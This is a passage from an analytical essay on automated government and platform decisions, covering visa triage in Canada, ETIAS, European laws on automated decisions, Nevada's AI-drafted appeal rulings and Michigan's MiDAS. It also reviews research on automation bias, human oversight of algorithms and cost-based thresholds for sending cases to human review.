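Das and colleagues also collected about 3,200 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, roughly 5% of which concerned visitor visas. One pregnant woman wanted her parents to be with her for a birth in November, after IRCC had refused their earlier application. Others were waiting to learn whether relatives could attend a wedding. People with quick, successful applications have less reason to post, and none of these applicants could tell whether software had affected their wait. IRCC's impact assessment rated the software's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", but the posts show why delay matters,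 since a visitor visa is of little use if it arrives after the event.

### When an officer sees no automatic approval

Officers might also treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning. IRCC trains them not to, so it evidently considers this possible. According to its impact assessment, officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis of an application.

That protection is useful but incomplete. Applications that the software approves normally reach an officer with the eligibility step already done, so an officer who has to assess eligibility can usually guess that the software did not approve the application. IRCC makes this guess less reliable by also sending some routine applications for full review. Sending more would make it even less reliable, but the department would lose some of the time it saved.

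Suppose the software approves the eligibility of 600 applicants out of 1,000, and 300 of the other 400 are also entitled to a visa. An officer who handles only those 400 sees a much higher share of weak applications and may become more suspicious. Some suspicion is statistically reasonable, but the reason the software did not approve an application, such as a lack of earlier trips, is already in the file. An officer who counts both the missing trips and the missing approval against an applicant counts the same fact twice. If this leads officers to refuse 120 people instead of the 100 who are not entitled to a visa, the extra 20 are false denials, even though the software refused nobody.

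No study has measured whether this happens in Canada. New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the visa software produces uneven results. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told the outlet that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that officers look for reasons to refuse once software has flagged a file as high-risk. Her argument is about risk flags, not missing approvals, and she has seen risk language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. IRCC could test the effect by giving officers the same past applications with and without a sign of automatic approval and comparing their decisions.

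The flags come from another program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns in confirmed fraud cases and identifies new applications that may need checking. Staff in a separate unit decide whether to investigate, and the program's output does not go directly to the officer deciding the case, which is a sensible precaution. Still, IRCC can keep its promise that software never refuses anyone while using software to choose who gets extra scrutiny.

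Applicants cannot formally challenge the sorting. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer, told New Canadian Media that the records applicants can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role. IRCC replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider.

### What the courts have examined

Canadian court cases about visa technology have mostly concerned Chinook, a spreadsheet program that shows officers a summary of each application and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. The immigration department, IRCC, says Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations.

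In one case, officers refused a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, and a visa to her son. The Federal Court (2024) set both refusals aside because the officer had not addressed her detailed explanation of why she wanted to study management. The judge found no sufficient connection between Chinook and that error, but warned that deleting all the program's working material every day "may not reflect best practice", particularly when an application carries a risk flag.

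Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe a consistent approach in several such cases. Applicants lose if they object to the technology only in general, because they have to connect it to a particular mistake. They can win without mentioning it if the officer's reasons are illogical or ignore important evidence. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that judges may be starting to require "clear evidence" of how software affected a decision.

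This approach protects refused applicants reasonably well if they can afford a court case, because courts reject poor reasons whether a person or software produced them. It does less for people still waiting, who have not yet been given reasons for a judge to review. The courts did not test the sorting software in any of these rulings.

### ETIAS, the EU's travel permit

The EU plans to let software issue most travel permits on its own. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) is for people who don't need a visa for short visits, such as British and American tourists. They will fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to travel to 30 European countries, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

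As of December 2026, ETIAS is not operating. The EU removed the planned start date, the last quarter of 2026, from the official website, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) called a 2026 launch unlikely in October. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) links the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new border database, and reports that more than 150 fraudulent websites were already targeting travellers. The rules below are therefore what the law requires, and nobody yet knows how well they will work.

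The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) sets out the procedure for travel authorisations. Software compares each application with European and international police and border databases, a watchlist of suspects and a set of risk rules. It also checks the applicant's answers to questions about matters such as serious convictions. Any match is called a *hit*. If there are no hits, the system "shall automatically issue a travel authorisation" (Article 21, in *Creation of the application file and examination of the application*).

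If there is a hit, staff at a central unit first check that it concerns the right person. A tourist who shares a name with a wanted man should get the permit once staff confirm that he is someone else. If the match is real or staff are unsure, the application goes to a national authority, which decides whether to issue or refuse the permit. The authority may never decide automatically on the basis of a risk rule and has to assess the individual case.

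The national authority must refuse if a hit shows that the passport is recorded as stolen, lost or invalid, or that a member state has entered an alert to refuse the person entry. An official can still notice that the record belongs to someone else, but can't override an alert that seems unfair. A human decision protects the applicant less here than with a risk rule, because the official lacks the authority to change the result.

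Refused applicants receive the reasons for the refusal and can appeal in the country that refused them. That country's law governs the appeal, so time limits and costs vary.

### Revoking a permit after a false grant

A border authority that wrongly approves a traveller may admit someone who attacks other people. In ETIAS, this risk exists for every applicant without a hit, because a dangerous person whom no database lists will get a permit as quickly as anyone else.

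An ETIAS permit is easier to undo than Instagram's password resets were, because it doesn't itself let anyone into Europe. It can last up to three years, but border guards can still refuse the holder entry. National authorities can also annul it if the holder never met the conditions, or revoke it if the holder no longer meets them. A later EU law, reproduced by EU Monitor, connects ETIAS to the main police and border database, so that a new entry ban or a report of a stolen passport automatically triggers a check of existing permits. This can give the authorities time to stop a journey before it begins.

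Revocation doesn't help if nobody enters an alert. It also doesn't remove a person who has already arrived, since officials still have to find them. The best time to correct errors is between the grant and the journey, and that period will be short for people who apply just before they fly.

Revoking permits can also cause false denials. A traveller whose recovered passport is still listed as stolen in the database might learn of the problem only at the airport. The holder of a revoked permit can appeal, but the national authority has to revoke a permit if its holder is under an entry ban, so a traveller in that position also needs to get the ban corrected, which could take much longer than the planned holiday.

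### France, Finland and Germany

Several European countries have general laws on automated decisions by public authorities, mostly under the exception for national law in Article 22 of the GDPR. To compare them, suppose a widow applies for a housing allowance and software refuses her because it counted a one-off insurance payment as regular income.

French law would allow that refusal. Under Article 47 of the 1978 data protection act, amended in 2018, an authority may leave an individual decision to software that doesn't use sensitive data such as health records. The authority must be able to explain in detail how the software treated the widow's case, and the decision is void if it doesn't disclose the use of an algorithm. But software alone may not decide an administrative appeal, so a person must take part if she asks the office or its superior to reconsider.

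This law follows the "machine decides, human hears appeals" design and treats grants and refusals alike. Like the Digital Services Act's rule on complaints, it leaves open how much the person hearing the appeal must do. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed the law and added that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

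Finland added its rules on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act in May 2023. Software may decide a case only if it needs no individual judgement, or if an official has already supplied that judgement. People must have written the decision rules in advance, which excludes a model that learns its own rules from old cases. A person affected by the decision must also be able to request a correction free of charge, so the widow could get a person to review the insurance payment.

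Under the Finnish act, an authority doesn't have to offer this correction procedure if it grants the request in full and the request doesn't concern another party. If software gives the widow her whole allowance, nobody needs to complain, but if it grants one separated parent's request to receive a child's benefit, the other parent may lose the money. Germany's exception for insurers depends only on whether the claimant got what they asked for.

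Germany's general rule on automated decisions treats approvals and refusals alike. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. Calculating a fee from a fixed table could qualify, but deciding whether a house extension spoils the character of a street could not, even if the software would approve the extension.

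Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code sets a looser rule for social benefits. Software may decide a case unless there is a reason for an official to handle it, and the authority must consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would miss. If the widow explained the insurance payment in a comment box, the office couldn't ignore her explanation just because the software processes only numbers. This could prevent the mistake before any appeal, provided that a person or program recognises the comment as important.

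| Rules | Can software alone approve? | Can software alone refuse? | What happens after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, visitor visas | Eligibility only | No | Request to reconsider, or court |
| ETIAS (not operating) | Yes, if no hit remains | No | Appeal under national law |
| France, general rule | Yes, without sensitive data | Yes, on the same terms | A person must take part in an administrative appeal |
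| Finland | Yes, if no individual judgement is needed | Yes, on the same terms | Free request for correction |
| Germany, general rule | Only if a law permits it and there is no discretion | Same | Ordinary objection or court |
| Germany, social benefits | Yes, unless the case needs an official | Same | Ordinary objection or court |

Unlike the Canadian and ETIAS rules, the French rule doesn't help people who never complain. But it lets an office with few staff concentrate on disputed cases, and officials don't have to handle straightforward refusals, such as when an applicant earns ten times the limit.

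### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada chose to use AI in appeals, a stage that France reserves for people. In 2024 its employment department agreed to pay Google about $1.4 million for a system to help with unemployment benefit appeals, as Gizmodo reported that September. Workers had reason to be wary of automation, since Michigan's software had wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud.

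A worker who appeals in Nevada gets a hearing before a referee, a state official. Under the plan, a language model receives the transcript and evidence, recommends a result and drafts the ruling. The referee reviews the draft, can change it and remains responsible for the decision. Officials told Gizmodo that this could cut the time for some rulings from several hours to about five minutes.

The referee has heard the witnesses, and so knows more than most people who check a machine's work. Five minutes may be enough for a referee who has already decided that the worker was unfairly dismissed and only needs to confirm that the draft matches, but a referee who waits for the recommendation before deciding can't check it against a two-hour transcript in that time. The department could reduce this risk by requiring referees to record their conclusion before they see the draft.

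Language models can also invent facts. New Canadian Media cites a Toronto Star report that IRCC refused a permanent residence applicant after a review assisted by generative AI made up details of her job duties. However, IRCC says its officers may not use such tools to decide applications. A similar error in Nevada could be hard to correct. The worker can appeal again to a state board and then to a court, but the court generally must accept factual findings that the evidence supports.

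Nevada does not appear to have published how often referees change the drafts, or whether the board reverses more rulings than before. Faster rulings would by themselves help someone waiting for money to pay the rent. To find out whether accuracy suffers, the department could have a second referee decide a random sample of the same cases from the recordings, without seeing the draft, and compare the results.

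## How well human reviewers correct machine decisions

Nevada's plan works only if the referee notices when a draft ruling is wrong. Laws that require a person to be involved in refusing a treatment or rejecting a complaint also depend on that person catching errors. Researchers have tested whether people do, mostly by showing them software-generated advice that the researchers know is wrong.

### Automation bias

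The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as relying too much on a machine's output while discounting information that contradicts it. Research on it began in aviation. People overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and followed its advice when it was wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong unusually often, so these figures measure how people react to bad advice, not how often hospitals make such mistakes.

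Training doesn't remove the problem. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each diagnosed up to six written cases, with suggestions from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The gap probably understates how much the errors lowered scores on the cases that contained them, because the average also covers the three cases without errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

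Forming an opinion first only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue before they saw the AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, they then moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the side the AI was on. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

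The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A reviewer who can confirm a ban with one click but must write a paragraph to lift it is in a similar position.

A warning may not help much either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from a program that used gender and nationality, along with a warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They followed that advice as often as others followed advice from a program that ignored both traits. The researchers paid participants according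 to how well the chosen applicants performed, which gave them little reason to put fairness first, and many real employers create the same incentive.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found a much weaker effect or none. This is a fair objection to much of the older research, but it applies less to the doctors in Pakistan, who were doing something close to their normal job. However, they had no real patients and may have been less careful than they would be in a clinic.

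### When overrides help and when they hurt

People do reject a machine's advice, in some settings often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges who saw a bail tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. An override improves the result only if it corrects a mistake by the tool.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a US city who could overrule software. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the software. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found that judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. On average, the misconduct rate among the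 people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the software had chosen the same number of people to release.

The better judges used relevant facts that the software lacked, such as drug problems. The weaker ones reacted to events unrelated to the case, and released fewer people for some time after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a violent felony while on release.

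The study measured misconduct before trial, so a judge who knowingly took a slightly higher risk to keep a parent at home would look less accurate. Human discretion can also soften a tool's effects. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, another bail score, in which the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions where the two differed.

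### Michigan's MiDAS system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. The system decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator.

Michigan's first review of its unemployment fraud findings found that 93% of those it checked were wrong, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The review covered 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A fuller count in the Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) shows that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had involved an investigator.

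The error rate was half as high in the cases investigators handled, but their review may not be the reason. Cases were not assigned at random, so investigators may have received stronger or weaker cases than those the computer handled. The count also leaves out everyone investigators cleared, because it covers only people who received a fraud penalty and did not appeal.

Suppose the computer referred 1,000 people, of whom 850 were innocent. If investigators cleared 732 of the innocent people and penalised everyone else, 118 of their 268 findings (44%) would be false, but they would have prevented 86% of the computer's mistakes. If only 440 of the 1,000 were innocent and investigators penalised everyone, 44% of their findings would again be false, but they would have prevented none of the computer's mistakes.

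For the same reason, Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* is too harsh in calling the 44% not much better than flipping a coin. If 85% of the people referred were innocent, 85% of the findings made by coin toss would be false.

The investigators' mistakes often came from the agency's own method. In an interim review of cases with staff involvement, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency found that 72% of the reversals arose because it had averaged wages over a whole quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Suppose a woman earned $3,900 in the first month of a quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits. Averaging spreads her pay over 13 weeks at $300 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who applied this method correctly would have confirmed the false finding.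 The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

The agency said that most of the "false" fraud findings did involve overpayments, but that the recipients had not intended fraud. Even so, investigators took part in roughly 10,000 fraud findings that the agency later withdrew, which is strong evidence that involving a person is not enough to prevent false findings.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

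Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

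*Humanwashing* (2026) adds that if a law exempts any system in which a person plays a part, companies have a reason to mention a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. Green would instead require an agency to justify the software publicly, and to show evidence that its plan for oversight works, before using the software.

Some reviewers do catch mistakes, including child-welfare staff whom Green himself cites. One experiment suggests that weak oversight is also partly a design problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was and a traffic-light rating of its answer in each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could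 be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

The law can also require more than a signature, as the Amsterdam court did when it dismissed the human involvement at Uber as symbolic. But this only happens if someone goes to court, which supports Green's point that the institution should prove its case beforehand.

Psyche's essay makes a related argument that audits are better than individual appeals because wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to appeal. The Michigan figures support this argument. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, while the agency's own review covered 62,784 that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them. But the review ended two to four years after the original findings, and someone who needs this month's rent can't wait that long, so an agency needs both audits and appeals.

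### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer may make decisions more accurate, but there are other reasons to have one. A reviewer can be independent of the person or system that made the first decision, have authority to depart from a rule that doesn't fit the case, and be accountable for the result.

Accuracy becomes a weaker reason for human review as the software improves. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the software's mistakes and wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions. If the software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer fixes 50 and adds 18. If it makes only 20, the reviewer fixes 10 and adds about 20. This reviewer adds more mistakes than they fix once the software's error rate falls below about 4%.

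Good software may also make reviewers less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. People may fail to benefit even from a model that is better than they are. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises, 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Meta already says its new moderation tools make fewer mistakes than its staff.

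Appeals are a better use of a reviewer's time because a larger share of appealed decisions are wrong. If 200 of 1,000 appealed decisions are wrong, the same reviewer fixes 100 of them and introduces 16 new errors. The reviewer may also see evidence that the software never had.

However good the software is, an organisation needs independent judgement to find out how well it performs. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first is less independent, so Nevada's referees should record their conclusions before they read the drafts.

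Authority to depart from the rule also remains important, because more accurate software applies a rule more faithfully even when the result is absurd. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that people may want a human able to override a rule when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. Michigan's investigators needed that authority over wage averaging. Formal permission may not be enough. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) argue that a judge or doctor may treat the software's recommendation as the default and fear the consequences of departing from it. Discretion can also allow bias, as when some of the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment overrode the fair program in favour of applicants of their own nationality.

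A person who is accountable for a decision can be made to explain it and can face consequences if it is bad. Software can weaken that accountability even when a person still signs the decision. In a natural experiment, Albright found that recommendations for leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. A likely reason is that judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the recommendation. A better model won't make anyone accountable, but the accountable person doesn't have to read every file. A senior official could be responsible for the whole system. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) similarly concludes that overseeing high-risk software is too big a task for individual judges alone.

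### A second model as reviewer

An organisation could have a second, independently built model check the first. That would be cheaper than human review, and the second model wouldn't get tired. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose each model gets a share *p* of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share that both get wrong is:

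*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 5%, so the first model makes 500 mistakes.

| Correlation | Mistakes the second model also makes | Cases where the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 950 |
| 0.26 | 149 | 703 |
| 0.36 | 196 | 608 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 |

The two middle values come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on the same factual claims. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, based on judgements read from the models' internal activity. Errors in their written answers had a similar average correlation of 0.25. A second model from another family is therefore worth having, but in this example it would still miss about six times as many mistakes as an independent one.

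More capable models make fewer mistakes in total, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as capability rose.

The second model is probably most useful for choosing which cases people review. With a correlation of 0.26, the two models disagree on about 700 of the 10,000 decisions, and the first model is wrong in half of those. A human reviewer has many more errors to correct in that group than in a random sample. The traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial worked similarly, averaging ratings from three models of different families. The doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the trial can't show how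 much the traffic light helped by itself.

People would still have to check some cases where both models agree, because shared mistakes appear only in those cases. If both models are given the same policy and the same incomplete file, neither will detect that a hacker posted the offending picture. A second model also can't be held accountable for the result.

### Being heard and winning

People tend to consider human decisions fairer than machine decisions. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to rate a fictional man's treatment on a seven-point scale. The man sought a refund, bail or a shorter sentence, and was always refused. The first experiment had 1,710 participants and the second, on bail alone, had 5,086.

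In the second experiment, ratings were 0.58 points lower when an algorithm decided than when a human judge did. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.30, whether a human or an algorithm decided. An algorithm that offered both would therefore be rated about as highly as a human judge who offered neither.

Since the man always lost, the benefit of a hearing can't have come from winning. The experiments don't show how much winning would have added. The participants were also judging a stranger's case, and someone who has just lost their own account may care much more about the result. Workplace research suggests that outcomes do matter. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites a meta-analysis in which a favourable outcome explained 24% of the variation in people's satisfaction with a task, though satisfaction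 isn't the same as fairness.

People are poor at telling real review from token review. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, in which adding a human judge who consulted an algorithm removed the fairness gap overall, even when the judge barely examined the case. The effect was only partial among Black liberals. This supports Green's warning, because an organisation can gain the public's trust with cursory review. Satisfaction surveys are therefore weak evidence that an appeal system works.

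Letting people explain more fully may still help them get an answer. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a more demanding appeal process for banned Reddit users. Moderators responded to 80% of the appeals that users completed, compared with 60% under the usual process. But users who finished may have had better cases, and the extra work could discourage others who deserved to win.

### Signs of real review

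*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation to judge independently. An auditor can check much of this from ordinary records.

Time per case is the easiest thing to measure, and it would reveal reviews as quick as those reported for Cigna's PxDx refusals. An average can hide very quick reviews, so the auditor should count the decisions that took only a few seconds.

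To correct a machine's decision, the reviewer should see the disputed post or medical record and whatever the person sent with the appeal, as well as the software's conclusion. Logs can show whether the reviewer opened those files before deciding.

An override rate near zero is a warning sign, but it could also mean the software is very good. A high rate can be worse, as the bail judges showed. Comparing reviewers who handle similar cases is more informative, and a blind second review of a sample can show who was right.

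Quotas can prevent careful review. A target of 60 cases an hour allows one minute for each, whatever the training manual recommends. Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee software such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise warns that approving every case by hand becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. An auditor should ask about targets and bonuses, and whether anyone has lost pay or work for disagreeing with the software too often.

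The most direct test is to give reviewers some cases that the organisation knows the software got wrong, as the medical experiments did, and count how many they catch. The test also needs cases that the software got right, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed every decision would get a perfect score.

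## Which errors should go to a human

To work out which decisions should go to its reviewers, an organisation needs to measure how often those reviewers make mistakes and judge how bad each kind of error is. People can reasonably disagree about that judgement.

### The threshold for a grant

Suppose someone asks to get back into an account, and software estimates the probability *p* that the request is legitimate. A false grant causes harm *G* and a false denial causes harm *D*, both measured relative to making the right decision. The harm can include distress or lost time as well as lost money.

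Granting the request is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*G*. Refusing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pD*. Granting is therefore better when:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *D*)

If a false grant causes a loss of 900 and a false denial a loss of 100, the threshold is 900 / 1,000, or 0.90. A request that is 85% likely to be genuine is below that. Granting it has an expected loss of 135 and refusing it 85, so the software should refuse, even though the requester will usually be the real owner.

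The threshold can also vary from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule and illustrative costs for card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while refusing a genuine one costs about $20 in annoyance, whatever its size. On Elkan's figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60% likely to be genuine, but a $1,000 payment only if that likelihood is at least 96%.

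The threshold depends on whose losses the company counts. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes a cost model that assigns no cost to rejections, for settings such as lending and hiring where nobody observes how rejected people would have done. If a company ignores most of the applicant's losses and sets *D* at 10 instead of 100, its threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

When people can't agree on the costs, an organisation can show how much the disagreement matters by testing a range of cost ratios. If a decision is the same at every plausible ratio, people don't need to agree on a figure. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which applies the same rule to donated kidneys, tests seven ratios, and the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.10 across them.

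### When a reviewer is worth the cost

Suppose a review costs *c* and the reviewer is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The expected loss from sending the request to that person is:

*c* + *e*[*pD* + (1 − *p*)*G*]

The part in square brackets is the average cost of a reviewer's mistake, which is a false denial if the request was genuine and a false grant if it wasn't. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula to decide when an expert should check automated predictions that a river is too warm for salmon.

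The table uses the costs from the account example, with a reviewer who costs 5 per case and errs 10% of the time.

| Chance the request is legitimate | Software's better choice | Software's expected loss | Expected loss with review | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Refuse | 30 | 71 | Automatic refusal |
| 0.60 | Refuse | 60 | 47 | Review |
| 0.90 | Either | 90 | 23 | Review |
| 0.95 | Grant | 45 | 19 | Review |
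| 0.99 | Grant | 9 | 15.8 | Automatic grant |

Software can refuse requests below about 0.53 and grant those above about 0.98, while people review the rest. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the same three zones for a reviewer who never errs, and shows that the middle zone vanishes if review costs too much. In this example, it vanishes at a cost of 72 per case. If a reviewer is right only half the time, paying for review is never worthwhile.

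At an accuracy of 0.90, the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, as often as software that grants every request. But all of the software's mistakes are false grants, which cost 900 each, while nine-tenths of the reviewer's are false denials, which cost 100 each. An organisation that compared only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the reviewer added nothing.

The formula assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the software's. Automation bias violates that assumption. A reviewer who confirms whatever the software proposes does not reduce the loss of 90 and adds 5 to it.

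Yu and colleagues' river example shows why one confidence cutoff rarely suits both kinds of error. They assume that missing a dangerously warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the reviewer is perfect, an expert should check an all-clear that has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a warning only if that chance exceeds 33%. They also built a more elaborate estimate of when the software would be wrong. It ranked the errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did, but led to a higher daily cost (0.567 against 0.416). An organisation with well-calibrated software may need only the software's confidence scores.

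Reviewers' time is limited, so they should start with the requests where review saves the most. In the table, review saves 67 at a probability of 0.90 and 26 at 0.95. The applicant's time counts too. If waiting for a reviewer adds a loss of 20 for each genuine applicant, the upper boundary drops from 0.98 to 0.96, and the software should grant more requests without review.

Before an organisation lets software decide a group of requests, it needs evidence that the group is as safe as it looks. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, notes that finding no errors in a sample doesn't establish an error rate of zero. In the account example, automatic grants make sense if fewer than 1.8% of the requests are illegitimate. By Lonkar's formula, an auditor who checked 163 requests at random and found none illegitimate could be 95% confident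 that the rate is below that limit. For a limit of 0.1%, the auditor would need to check about 2,995 requests and find none illegitimate, and more if many came from the same source, such as one group of fraudsters.

### How appeals change the threshold

A false denial does less harm if the person can get it reversed. Suppose half of the people who are wrongly refused file an appeal, 80% of those appeals succeed, and a successful appeal removes 80% of the harm. Appeals then remove 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%, of the harm from false denials, so *D* falls from 100 to 68. The threshold rises to 900 / 968, or about 0.93.

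A working appeals process justifies a stricter first decision. For a request with a 92% chance of being legitimate, the expected loss without appeals is 72 for granting and 92 for refusing, so the software should grant it. With appeals, the expected loss from refusing falls to about 63, so the software should refuse and let the owner appeal.

If the organisation then lets software reject every appeal, *D* returns to 100 and the stricter threshold is no longer justified. Refusing someone at 0.92 would cause a loss of 92, while granting access would cause a loss of 72. A company that defends a strict automated ban by pointing to its appeal process should be able to show that the process corrects mistakes.

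Impostors also appeal. If half of them do and hearing each appeal adds a loss of 5, refusing the same request has an expected loss of about 65, before counting any impostor who wins. If the people hearing the appeals let about one impostor in five through, refusing no longer has an advantage.

The average of 68 also combines an average loss of 36 for people who appeal with the full loss of 100 for those who don't. A stricter threshold puts more people in both groups, so it is hardest on those who don't know how to appeal or don't expect an appeal to work.

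Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why appeals can be efficient despite these problems. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong, so letting them start the appeal focuses reviewers on a small set of cases where review is likely to help.

### What the formula leaves out

#### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The threshold formula assumes that the organisation must decide now. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, studied choices that can wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land. The owner can preserve it now and still develop it later, but can't undo development. Meanwhile, the owner may learn which use is more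 valuable. If *B*₀ is the later benefit of preserving the land and *B*₁ the later benefit of developing it, keeping the choice open is worth:

*E*[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(*E*[*B*₀], *E*[*B*₁])

*E* means the expected value. The part before the minus sign is what the owner can expect by learning the benefits and then choosing. The part after it is the best the owner can expect by choosing on today's averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

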